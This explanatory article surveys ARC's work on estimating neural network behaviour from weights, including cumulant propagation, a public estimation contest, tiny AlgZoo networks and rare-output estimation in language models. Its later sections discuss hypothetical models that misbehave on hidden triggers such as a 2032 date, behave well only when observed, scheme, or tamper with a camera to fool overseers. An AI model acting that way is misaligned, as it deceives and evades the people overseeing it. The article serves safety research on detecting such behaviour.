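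Jacob Hilton of ARC accepts that anyone who looks at enough questions will find some coincidences that have no reason. Ten bits can single out any of about 1,000 possible coincidences, and if each has a 1 percent chance, about ten should happen by luck. Under the principle, coincidences need a reason only when they are much more common than that.

### Missed structure, selected arguments and arbitrary bits

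The cubes in Fermat's equation show that one overlooked relation can overturn a heuristic conclusion. ARC's answer is to search for structure thoroughly enough that further surprises become unlikely. This may work for averages but fail for rare events, as in an example from Christiano and colleagues. Fifteen frictionless balls start on the left half of a pool table and move in random directions. If the balls are treated as independent, each soon has almost exactly a 50 percent chance of being on the left, with a bias that shrinks exponentially. This estimate gets the 50 percent right but the bias wrong, because balls that move almost parallel to the dividing line stay on the left, and the chance that all 15 do so shrinks only like 1/t^15, where t is the time. After long enough, this accounts for most of the bias. Estimating how often a network fails catastrophically requires getting such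 small numbers right.

Selected arguments can mislead an estimator even if each one is valid. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who reveals only the positive terms of a long sum can push the estimate far too high.

Letting two sides debate doesn't solve this. Suppose each term of a sum is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so its average is zero. If the sides take turns choosing which terms to reveal, one can add 2 each time while the other can subtract only 1. For some infinite sums, the estimate then grows without limit although the true total is finite. Christiano and colleagues reply that estimates remain reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and that the worst failures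 seem limited to badly behaved quantities. The first part of this reply doesn't help much if the arguments come from an AI system that benefits from a good result.

The bit counts depend on a reference class, the set of circuits we imagine this one was drawn from. Noticing the final OR takes 1 bit only because ARC assumed that every gate is an AND or an OR. If the gate could have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs, it would take 4 bits. Hilton concedes that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem is unresolved. For the eight-input circuit, a few bits more than 23 would hardly matter. For a trained language model, nobody knows what the reference class should be, so two people could rank the same explanations differently.

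Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a target that is easier to score than that of its earlier work, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, with suitable advice about structure, an estimate deduced from a network's weights can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

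## Estimating a random network's behaviour from its weights

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, however large or deep the network is. ARC now measures its own estimates against sampling, which gives it a benchmark it lacked before 2025 for deciding whether an estimate is good enough.

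ARC also has a practical reason to want a better method than sampling. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, a program that takes a model's output and returns 1 if acting on it would be catastrophic and 0 if not. They could search for kinds of input that make the detector's average output high, and train the model to lower that average. But they would have to estimate the average repeatedly, and sampling is far too slow for this if catastrophes are rare.

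In ARC's example, someone studies the detector and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that the model's workings make these conditions independent. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold with probability 10^−18. It would take about 10^18 random runs to see this happen once, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. But if a single trigger phrase could make all three conditions hold, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

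### The matching sampling principle

ARC first tried to state its conjecture as follows. For every network design there is an estimator, G, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, such that for any ε above zero:

- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² samples would give.
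- G is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it deduces its estimate from the weights.

This version fails because the explanation can contain the answer. If the network's average output is 0.98315, the explanation can be "0.98315", and G can return that number.

ARC's repair is to give the network two inputs, a context c and a remainder x. G has to estimate the average over x for a context that someone draws at random after the explanation is complete. The condition on the error becomes

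E over c of [(G's estimate for c − E over x of M(c, x))²] ≤ ε² × E over c of [variance over x of M(c, x)].

A 100-bit context gives 2^100 different answers, too many for an explanation of the permitted length to list. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts because a context could encode any program, and an explanation written beforehand couldn't contain any information about that program.

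An example shows why ARC believes this. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49 percent of inputs, but a simple heuristic gives an estimate of 50 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A mechanistic estimator can't use samples in this way, but under the no-coincidence principle the difference should have a cause that an explanation can describe. For instance, several gates might use the same input. The circuit "(a and b) and (b and c)" is true for 1/8 of inputs, but treating its two halves as independent gives 1/16.

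Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and about 49 percent of their 1,024 settings happen to give a 1. There is no deeper reason for that number, so the explanation is only that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. G then runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings and gets the exact answer, while 1,024 random samples would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points. If G can run only 512 settings, it treats the rest as coin flips, and its expected squared error is a quarter of that from 512 random samples. Because of cases like this, the principle is only that G can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure.

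The conjecture is bold because it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The estimate would have to come from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the two networks' strategies.

### What "mechanistic" means

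The principle would be trivial without its third condition, because sampling itself would satisfy it. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with n input bits outputs 0 on average, and G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, because G changes only the terms it has calculated, as in the square-root example. Even if the network always outputs 1, G can't return 1 until someone supplies an explanation of why.

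ARC also applies the rule to the parts of a network. If two units rise and fall together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they do so in general. It may choose at random what to examine, as long as it draws no conclusion about the parts it leaves out. The rule is meant to avoid being fooled by a model that behaves well only when it is being observed.

It can be hard to say whether a method is mechanistic. For certain activation functions, Wu and colleagues compute a unit's average output as a weighted sum of the function's values at 100 fixed points. They concede in a footnote that this is arguably not mechanistic and leave the question for later. How to classify such a small step would hardly matter in practice, but a conjecture about every possible network needs a definition of "mechanistic" that settles such cases.

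### Following a bell curve through the layers

ARC began with problems in which everything is random, so there is no structure to explain. In 2025 ARC reported a mechanistic method for estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the right side of all k random planes. This is equivalent to the chance that a single random layer of ReLUs outputs all zeros. ARC also reported methods for estimating the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s.

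The most developed result is Wu and colleagues' for random MLPs, networks made only of fully connected layers. Each layer has n units, and each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over these inputs, given its weights. This is harder than predicting the average behaviour of such networks over all possible weights, which is the subject of most theory of random networks.

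The method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022. For a network, it summarizes how the values at each layer are distributed, updating the summary one layer at a time. The simplest useful summary is the mean of each unit and the covariance of each pair of units. If the values at a layer have means μ and covariances Σ, multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives values with means exactly Wμ and covariances exactly WΣWᵀ.

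ReLU is the difficult step. Take one unit whose input z is Gaussian with mean 0 and spread (standard deviation) s. ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, so the average output is

∫ from 0 to ∞ of z · e^(−z²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dz = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s.

The average of the squared output is s²/2, because half of the original s² comes from positive values. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of about 0.34s². For two different units with mean 0, ReLU reduces the covariance to roughly a quarter of its original value, because each unit passes on changes in its input only half the time.

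These numbers are exact or nearly so, but the next layer brings a real approximation. Consider the network

ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y)),

where x and y are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and spread 1. The difference inside the outer ReLU has mean 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68, so its spread is about 0.83. If it were Gaussian, the average output would be 0.4 × 0.83, or about 0.33. The true average is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. The estimate is too high because the difference isn't Gaussian. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, whenever x and y are both negative.

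A unit that adds up hundreds of earlier units with random weights is much closer to Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, so the approximation improves as the network gets wider. For more accuracy, the method also tracks higher cumulants, which are zero for an exact Gaussian and otherwise measure how a distribution departs from one. Third-order cumulants describe lopsidedness and three-way relations between units, and fourth-order ones describe, among other things, how heavy the tails are. Just 256 units have about 2.8 million different third-order cumulants.

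To carry these through ReLU, Wu and colleagues replace the function with the polynomial that fits it best over the range where each unit's values usually fall. This works well for different units but badly when the same unit appears twice. At width 256, the correlation between two units is typically around 1/16, and the quarter rule is then only about 2 percent too low. For a unit's variance (its covariance with itself), the rule gives 0.25s² instead of 0.34s², which is 27 percent too low. The method therefore calculates variances exactly and treats higher cumulants that involve a repeated unit similarly. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and a related one, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

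### The theorem and the measurements

Tracking means and covariances takes about n³ operations per layer. A single run of the network takes about n² per layer, so the estimate takes as much computation as n samples, up to a constant factor. Its squared error shrinks like 1/n². Sampling would need about n² samples to match that, which is about n times as much computation.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version for networks of a fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials. As n grows, their basic algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε², averaged over the random weights, in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a version that stores the higher cumulants in a compressed form takes time of order n/ε². Both results require that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks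 in their experiments, although they believe the proof can be extended.

The assumption of fixed depth matters more, because the constant factors in the theorem can grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers, with cumulants up to order K, the squared error divided by the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Their measurements roughly fit this. The corresponding error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

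The tests used ReLU networks of width 256, with about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With 8, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants, the highest order tried. Spreading the samples more evenly over the inputs, a standard way to improve sampling, helped by a factor of only 1 to 10.

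These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the method still came out ahead with 2 hidden layers but generally did less well. Wu and colleagues attribute this to inefficient code for operations that account for little of the arithmetic. That seems plausible, but they haven't yet shown that better code would close the gap.

### Rare events

Sampling does worst on rare events. For an event with probability p, the estimate from N samples has an expected squared error of about p/N. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller once p falls below 1/N.

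To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. With cumulants up to third order, the method took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30 percent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which are 100 times rarer than sampling could handle with the same computation.

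Cumulant propagation also beat two methods that extrapolate from samples. One fits a Gaussian to the sampled means and variances and computes the probability from its tail, and the other also uses sampled third cumulants. Cumulant propagation stayed ahead until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695. Beyond that, no method did much better than guessing zero. The method therefore gains several orders of magnitude, but it is still far from reaching the 10^−18 in ARC's example. The event is also much simpler than a catastrophe, since it only requires a single number to exceed a threshold, and nobody has trained the network to hide anything.

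The estimates can also replace samples in training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated error instead of the error measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

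### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC ran a public contest on the problem with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each unit in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

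The warm-up round of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 units wide and 8 layers deep. The next round began on 18 June with networks 32 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the details of the last round.

| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
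|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, closed 17 October 2026 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

AIcrowd doesn't appear to have published final results for either phase, although an entrant gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners. When AIcrowd opened Phase 2, it said that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how this happened with one Phase 1 entry. The entry began as an analytic method, which calculates its estimate from the weights without samples. It was no more accurate than the covariance-propagation program that came with the contest materials. Three attempts to improve its treatment of covariances failed, and the theoretically exact formula did worst, because errors that had partly cancelled no longer did. The entrant then found that plain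 sampling with 5,000 inputs beat the analytic method by a factor of 4.4 on the contest's score.

The entrant switched to sampling and improved it in two ways. The program runs every input x together with −x. Since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, the average over such a pair has a variance of 0.09s² at the first layer, compared with 0.17s² for two unrelated inputs. The program also adjusts the batch of inputs so that their covariances exactly match those of the intended distribution.

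| Entry | Score × 10^7 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 66.2 |
| Sampling in pairs, 5,000 inputs | 8.0 |
| The same, with matched covariances | 3.9 |
| The same, with 10,000 inputs | 2.9 |

The final sampler scored 23 times better than the entrant's own analytic method. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which multiplies the squared error by the share of the budget used, or by a tenth if that share is smaller. A method that uses 1 percent of the budget therefore gets the same multiplier as one that uses 10 percent, while a sampler can use the other 9 percent to run more inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling at equal computation, which at width 256 allowed only 512 samples. The two were about equal at the Phase 1 size. The depth at which sampling overtook the analytic method rose with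 width, from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

More elaborate analytic methods didn't help much at 32 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an earlier edition of the survey, reports that one entrant found the gain from third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Small errors in the estimated means carry over from one layer to the next without growing or shrinking, so they accumulate over all 32 layers.

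The best documented entries combined careful sampling with some analysis. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output, so an estimator can handle the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 very evenly spread directions and skipped units that were almost always off. One of them, Team Puffi, also calculated the averages at layer 9 analytically and used their difference from the sampled averages to correct the final result. According to jamesrahenry, this correction cut the squared error by 17.6 percent. The team's separate estimator, which used no sampling, scored about 18 times worse than the one that combined sampling with analysis.

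The survey covers only what entrants chose to publish, and many of the top scorers published nothing. The organisers' final rescoring removed two entries whose errors were too small for any known technique to explain. The top remaining entry had about a fifth of the squared error of the evenly spread samplers, and its author hasn't said how it works.

These results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires that a good enough mechanistic method exists, even if no one has found it. But they count against ARC's expectation that such methods would beat sampling on random networks. Wu and colleagues list matching sampling on very deep networks as an open problem, even when the weights are random.

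For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so the conjectured error with third-order cumulants should be 8³ = 512 times smaller. The change seems to have worked. *Everything we tried*, a full account published in September by an entrant called 504aldo, describes a third-order method that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling and about 70 times better than the covariance-propagation example.

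The third-order algorithm as Wu and colleagues describe it would have used 3.7 times the allowed computation. 504aldo's program keeps a separate record of the non-Gaussian behaviour that each layer adds, and compresses the older records because they become simpler as they pass through more layers. It also replaces the fourth-order terms that need the most computation with a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer. This roughly halved the squared error with almost no extra computation, and 504aldo doesn't know why it works so well.

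Adding samples to this method didn't help. 504aldo calculated that a mixed method would need to reduce the variance of sampling at least 33-fold to be worthwhile, and the best available reduction was 1.5-fold. Adding samples did help a weaker analytic method. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that combined three parts covariance propagation with one part sampling and scored 25 percent better than the baseline, though more than 50 times worse than 504aldo.

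On 10 September, 504aldo ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard. The leaders had slightly smaller errors and used less computation, but they hadn't published their methods. The evidence that analytic methods won Phase 2 is therefore strong but incomplete.

A winning program might still not be the kind of method ARC wants. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $30,000 across the two phases for the methods that most improve understanding, and say that ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. 504aldo directed Anthropic's Claude, which wrote all the code, and fitted the numbers in the fourth-order shortcut to eight sample networks. The program therefore relies on other networks resembling those eight. That is reasonable when all the networks come from the same random process, but ARC's working rule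 forbids this kind of inference.

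## Estimating the behaviour of trained networks from their weights

An estimator for random networks can treat the weights as typical draws from a known distribution. Training makes the weights untypical, so an estimator for a trained network has to find and use the structure that training created. AIcrowd calls this the ultimate goal of ARC's contest and "remarkably hard", so the contest starts with random networks.

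In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, which presents very small trained networks as test cases. The networks have 8 to 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks on short sequences. ARC has spent by far the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

### A network with ten weights

These networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and keep a short list of values, the state, as memory. The state starts at zero, and at each step

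new state = ReLU(A × old state + B × next number),

where A and B are tables of weights. After the last number, the network multiplies the state by a third table to get a score for each position, and it answers with the position that has the highest score.

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two values in its state and reads two numbers, x and y. It has to identify the second-largest number, which is the smaller of the two, so it only has to compare them. ARC found weights that do this perfectly. They make the state (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) after the first step and (ReLU(y − x), ReLU(x − y)) after the second. In the final state, only the first value is above zero if y is larger, and only the second if x is larger.

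The trained network does almost the same, but its weights don't match as neatly. After a rescaling that leaves its answers unchanged, the final state for positive x is

(ReLU(y − ax), ReLU(cx − y)), where a is at most 1 and c is at least 1.

If y is below ax, only the second unit is on, and the network correctly answers that y is smaller. If y is above cx, only the first unit is on, and the network correctly answers that x is smaller. Between these limits both units are on, and the answer depends on how their contributions balance. Negative x gives three similar cases, so there are six regions. Within each region, the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results.

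The network is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, its preference for y over x as the smaller number is px − qy, with p and q positive, and it would be perfect if p equalled q. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2^11, or 2,048. The network therefore errs only in two thin wedges next to the line x = y. The inputs are independent Gaussians with the same spread, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is the share of a full circle that the wedges take up:

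1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. ARC computed it with a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The explanation also does well on surprise accounting, which counts the bits of unexplained luck in an argument. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in A has absolute value above 1, takes 14 bits. Comparing the two coefficients in each of the four safe regions takes 4 more. The two near-equalities take 11 bits each, so the total is about 40. ARC calls an explanation complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. ARC hasn't measured that number, but thinks 40 is plausible because training probably had to make p and q nearly equal.

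### From 32 weights to 432

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impossible for networks that take more steps, because each step can divide every existing region again. A network with 16 units that reads ten numbers has 160 on/off states, so there could be up to 2^160 patterns, although many can never occur. Even at one bit per region, the explanation would soon need more bits than the weights themselves, which take about 14,000 bits for 432 weights stored at 32 bits each. Checking the regions would also take far longer than sampling.

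The next network ARC analysed has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC noticed approximate symmetries between the network's regions, which allowed one calculation to cover several of them. The estimate is about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. A single estimate might be accurate by luck, so ARC added noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the altered networks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one.

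The third network has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 units do. The values of two of them add up to the largest number so far, M. When the network reads the next number, x, the first unit becomes M and the second becomes ReLU(x − M), so their new sum is the larger of M and x. On the sequence 3, 5, 4, the two values go from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0).

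The other three units use this pair to compute maxima. One computes the largest number so far minus the latest number. The other two do the same, but one leaves out the number just before the latest, and the other leaves out the number two places before it. A leave-one-out maximum equals the overall maximum unless the missing number was the largest, in which case it equals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-unit network that uses all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 percent of the time.

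But that doesn't explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to units in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and ARC hasn't explained how the errors in them affect the network's answers. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the 95.3 percent, and has challenged others to find a method that matches sampling on this network.

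The challenge still appears to be open. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), which announced his return as executive director in August 2026, Paul Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us". One commenter there claimed to have used a private tool to compute the 432-weight network's exact accuracy, 0.953019, and reported the same six digits from sampling. This match is suspicious, because sampling would need nearly 200 billion runs to be reliable to six digits. The tool may simply have sorted sampled errors into types and added them up again. The commenter also doesn't report the squared error over noisy copies of this network, a test ARC suggested.

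Outside researchers have described more of the units, but largely by observing their activity. ARC would want someone to deduce the same patterns from the weights. The difficulty shows how far ARC is from explaining a language model this way. Larger networks may still be possible to explain, since an automated method might find structure that people miss.

### Rare outputs of small language models

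Exact explanations are out of reach for language models, but looking inside a model may still help to estimate something that sampling can't. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would assign the highest probability to a given next token. They used eight simple kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish tokens, with each token drawn independently.

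The experiments used 256 target tokens for each model and kind of input, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true probabilities came from running each model on 2^32 (4.3 billion) inputs. Each method could use only 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, q, where the rare event is more common. Each hit x then counts as p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose an event happens only when two particular tokens appear in two particular places, and each has a probability of 1/1,000 under p. If q puts each token in its place half the time, a quarter of the samples are hits. Each hit counts as (1/500)², or four in a million, so the estimate is a quarter of that, or one in a million, which is the correct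 probability.

Wu and Hilton's first version makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. It chooses these tokens using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. The second version takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together. It adapts a technique for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

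The other two methods use the model's internal values. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on n inputs and records the final vector that determines the scores. It splits each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples, then combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial vectors, or about 4.3 billion for the permitted budget. QLD uses sorting to avoid going through them all. The second method is simpler and fits a bell curve to the difference between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token.

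Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and the bell curve method was barely better than guessing a constant. The importance sampling method that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

The comparison was not a strong test of how much a network's internal structure can help with estimation. The inputs were only 21 to 34 tokens long, and gradient-guided search could often find inputs that produced the target. QLD used only the last layer, while Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, says the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of intermediate layers. QLD also treats the two parts of each vector as independent, though they are only known to be uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu (2026),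 in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

The scoring may also have helped importance sampling. Importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero, which make Wu and Hilton's error measure infinite, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would know those probabilities in practice, so they propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment.

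They also propose a new method that splits a rare event into more common steps. It starts with artificial final-layer vectors and keeps those where the target token comes closest to being the model's top prediction. It makes slightly changed copies of these, then repeats the process with a higher threshold for keeping vectors. If each of nine steps keeps a tenth of the vectors, the estimate is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone looking for catastrophic failures might prefer. Both methods can generate vectors that no actual text would produce, and neither explains how earlier layers work.

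ARC still expects methods that read a model's internals to be necessary in the worst case. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random. Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers might fail to write documents convincing enough to trigger the misbehaviour. But an estimator might detect that three units respond to different details of the date, and that the model would misbehave if all three were active. It could then estimate the probability of misbehaviour without anyone finding documents that trigger it.

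Developers could also use such an estimate in training. Lowering an estimate based on internal structure might remove a trigger that no search can find, whereas lowering an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, where developers search for bad cases and train on them. Hilton acknowledged in October 2025 that ARC had not shown that its methods beat sampling on realistic transformers.

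### Building the explanation during training

A good explanation may exist but be difficult to find, because a network's structure can be hard to recover from its finished weights, as cryptographic obfuscation shows. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation while the network trains, and calls this version of its conjecture "train and explain".

A training algorithm T takes a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data, and returns the trained weights. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an algorithm E that takes the same seed and returns an explanation, running for at most a constant factor longer than T. An estimator given this explanation should do at least as well as sampling, on average over seeds. Because E has the seed, it can follow training step by step.

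If E takes as long as T, developers have to do twice as much computation. ARC considers this a small burden if it avoids a catastrophe. But the conjecture only states that a suitable E exists. Christiano hopes that gradient descent can find explanations as it finds weights, once researchers know how to set up the search. ARC's earlier *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called the search for explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be feasible.

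David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he had become very sceptical of this plan. One of his concerns is that a company might start from a base model it trained years earlier without recording an explanation. He thinks ARC accepts that this could make the plan fail, or that the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

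Matolcsi's biggest concern is about facts that a model has learned from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which no analysis of the weights could derive. An explanation of the model therefore has to include such a fact as an assumption. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as an assumption, we can't use it to tell whether the model is only pretending.

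Demanding more explanation creates a different problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search rewarded for connecting the two facts might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory. This could take any amount of computation, and the search might use up its compute budget before it reaches the parts of the model that matter for safety.

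Mark Xu of ARC replied that training already solves a similar problem. The weights have limited capacity, and gradient descent determines which facts the model memorises and which it derives from a general rule, without anyone specifying this. A well-designed search for explanations could make the same choices. It would treat "Obama" as a given because the model has memorised it, but it would have to explain deception, since deception depends on the model's reasoning about how to achieve its goals.

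Matolcsi wasn't persuaded by Xu's analogy. He sees why a preference for simplicity helps training find a good model, but that preference doesn't rule out a scheming one. The search would have to reliably explain scheming, even where scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, while leaving out many other things that don't affect it either. The analogy doesn't show how a search could distinguish scheming from those other things.

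Jacob Hilton at first hoped that ARC could make useful progress without settling the question about real-world facts. After more discussion he agreed that no realistic application to alignment can avoid it. He still thinks it makes sense to develop explanations for purely mathematical tasks first, because that should make the question more concrete. He also sees a case for some work on both at once.

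Winer has since suggested measuring facts about a model's inputs that nobody can deduce from its weights, such as how often people ask for help with homework. He thinks this is safe because nothing has shaped nature to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. One can therefore learn about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. For example, if the inputs follow a Gaussian with a known spread and an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output. This is more accurate than running the same number of samples through the model and averaging the outputs.

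Winer's suggestion answers the part of Matolcsi's objection about where the inputs come from, but it doesn't settle which facts stored in the weights an explanation may take for granted. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of the problem.

### Good results for the wrong reasons

ARC also hopes to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection. This means explaining why a model normally gets good results, then flagging any input where it gets a good result for a different reason. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that people watch on camera. The picture looks the same whether the diamond is safe or the AI has tampered with the camera, but its cause is different.

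Detection is difficult because many differences are harmless. For example, a model given an unfamiliar programming language might use its parts in a combination that never occurred in training. A detector that flags every new combination would constantly raise false alarms, but one that ignores new combinations might miss the tampering. False alarms are among the objections that worry Hilton most.

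Matolcsi raises a related problem with explanations that rely on goals. People often use them, for example when they say a shop has food because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. "The AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" has the same form, but it is equally true of an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera. An explanation can't describe every action of every agent in detail, and Matolcsi doesn't know how ARC would decide when a goal is a sufficient explanation.

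ARC doesn't have an answer to this yet. Winer writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't say even roughly how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

Christiano describes using an estimator more directly, to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated the current situation. He expects this probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator has no concept of "trying". This avoids classifying anomalies, but it fails if the model can take over in a way that an investigation would miss. Christiano acknowledges this and says that part of the answer requires philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of what people observe.

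### Triggers that are too rare

Matolcsi also doubts that estimates of the probability of catastrophe can be precise enough. Testers who don't know what would trigger a model have to use a very broad distribution of inputs, in which the trigger may be extraordinarily rare. Suppose the trigger has probability 10^−40, but a harmless model would produce something that counts as a catastrophe by accident with probability 10^−20. The trigger would add almost nothing to the total probability, and a tiny error in the estimate would hide it.

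Wu and Hilton accept that this use of their methods requires a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could never meet it by accident. For example, the definition might require a long sequence of actions that only make sense together. Such a definition would lower the background rate, but the estimator would still have to distinguish 10^−40 from zero.

Hilton suggests making the trigger less rare by choosing a better distribution. For example, a model might detect that a document dated 2032 is fake because it names the wrong president. Testers could randomise the name and other details they can't predict, so that some of the documents might pass as real. Testers could also define a distribution by a condition, such as having a certain hash, even if they can't produce any inputs that meet it. Both suggestions require testers to have some idea of what the trigger might be. One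 of Hilton's main worries is still that noise will obscure the estimates.

### The odds of success

Matolcsi thinks ARC's full plan has about zero chance of working, and reports that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20 percent. He would change his mind if one method could explain several networks that do different algorithmic tasks. The AlgZoo networks, which cover four such tasks, could provide this test. Hilton's case for the work depends less on the full plan. He thinks a formal theory of explanations that clearly works on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if nobody can yet say exactly what.

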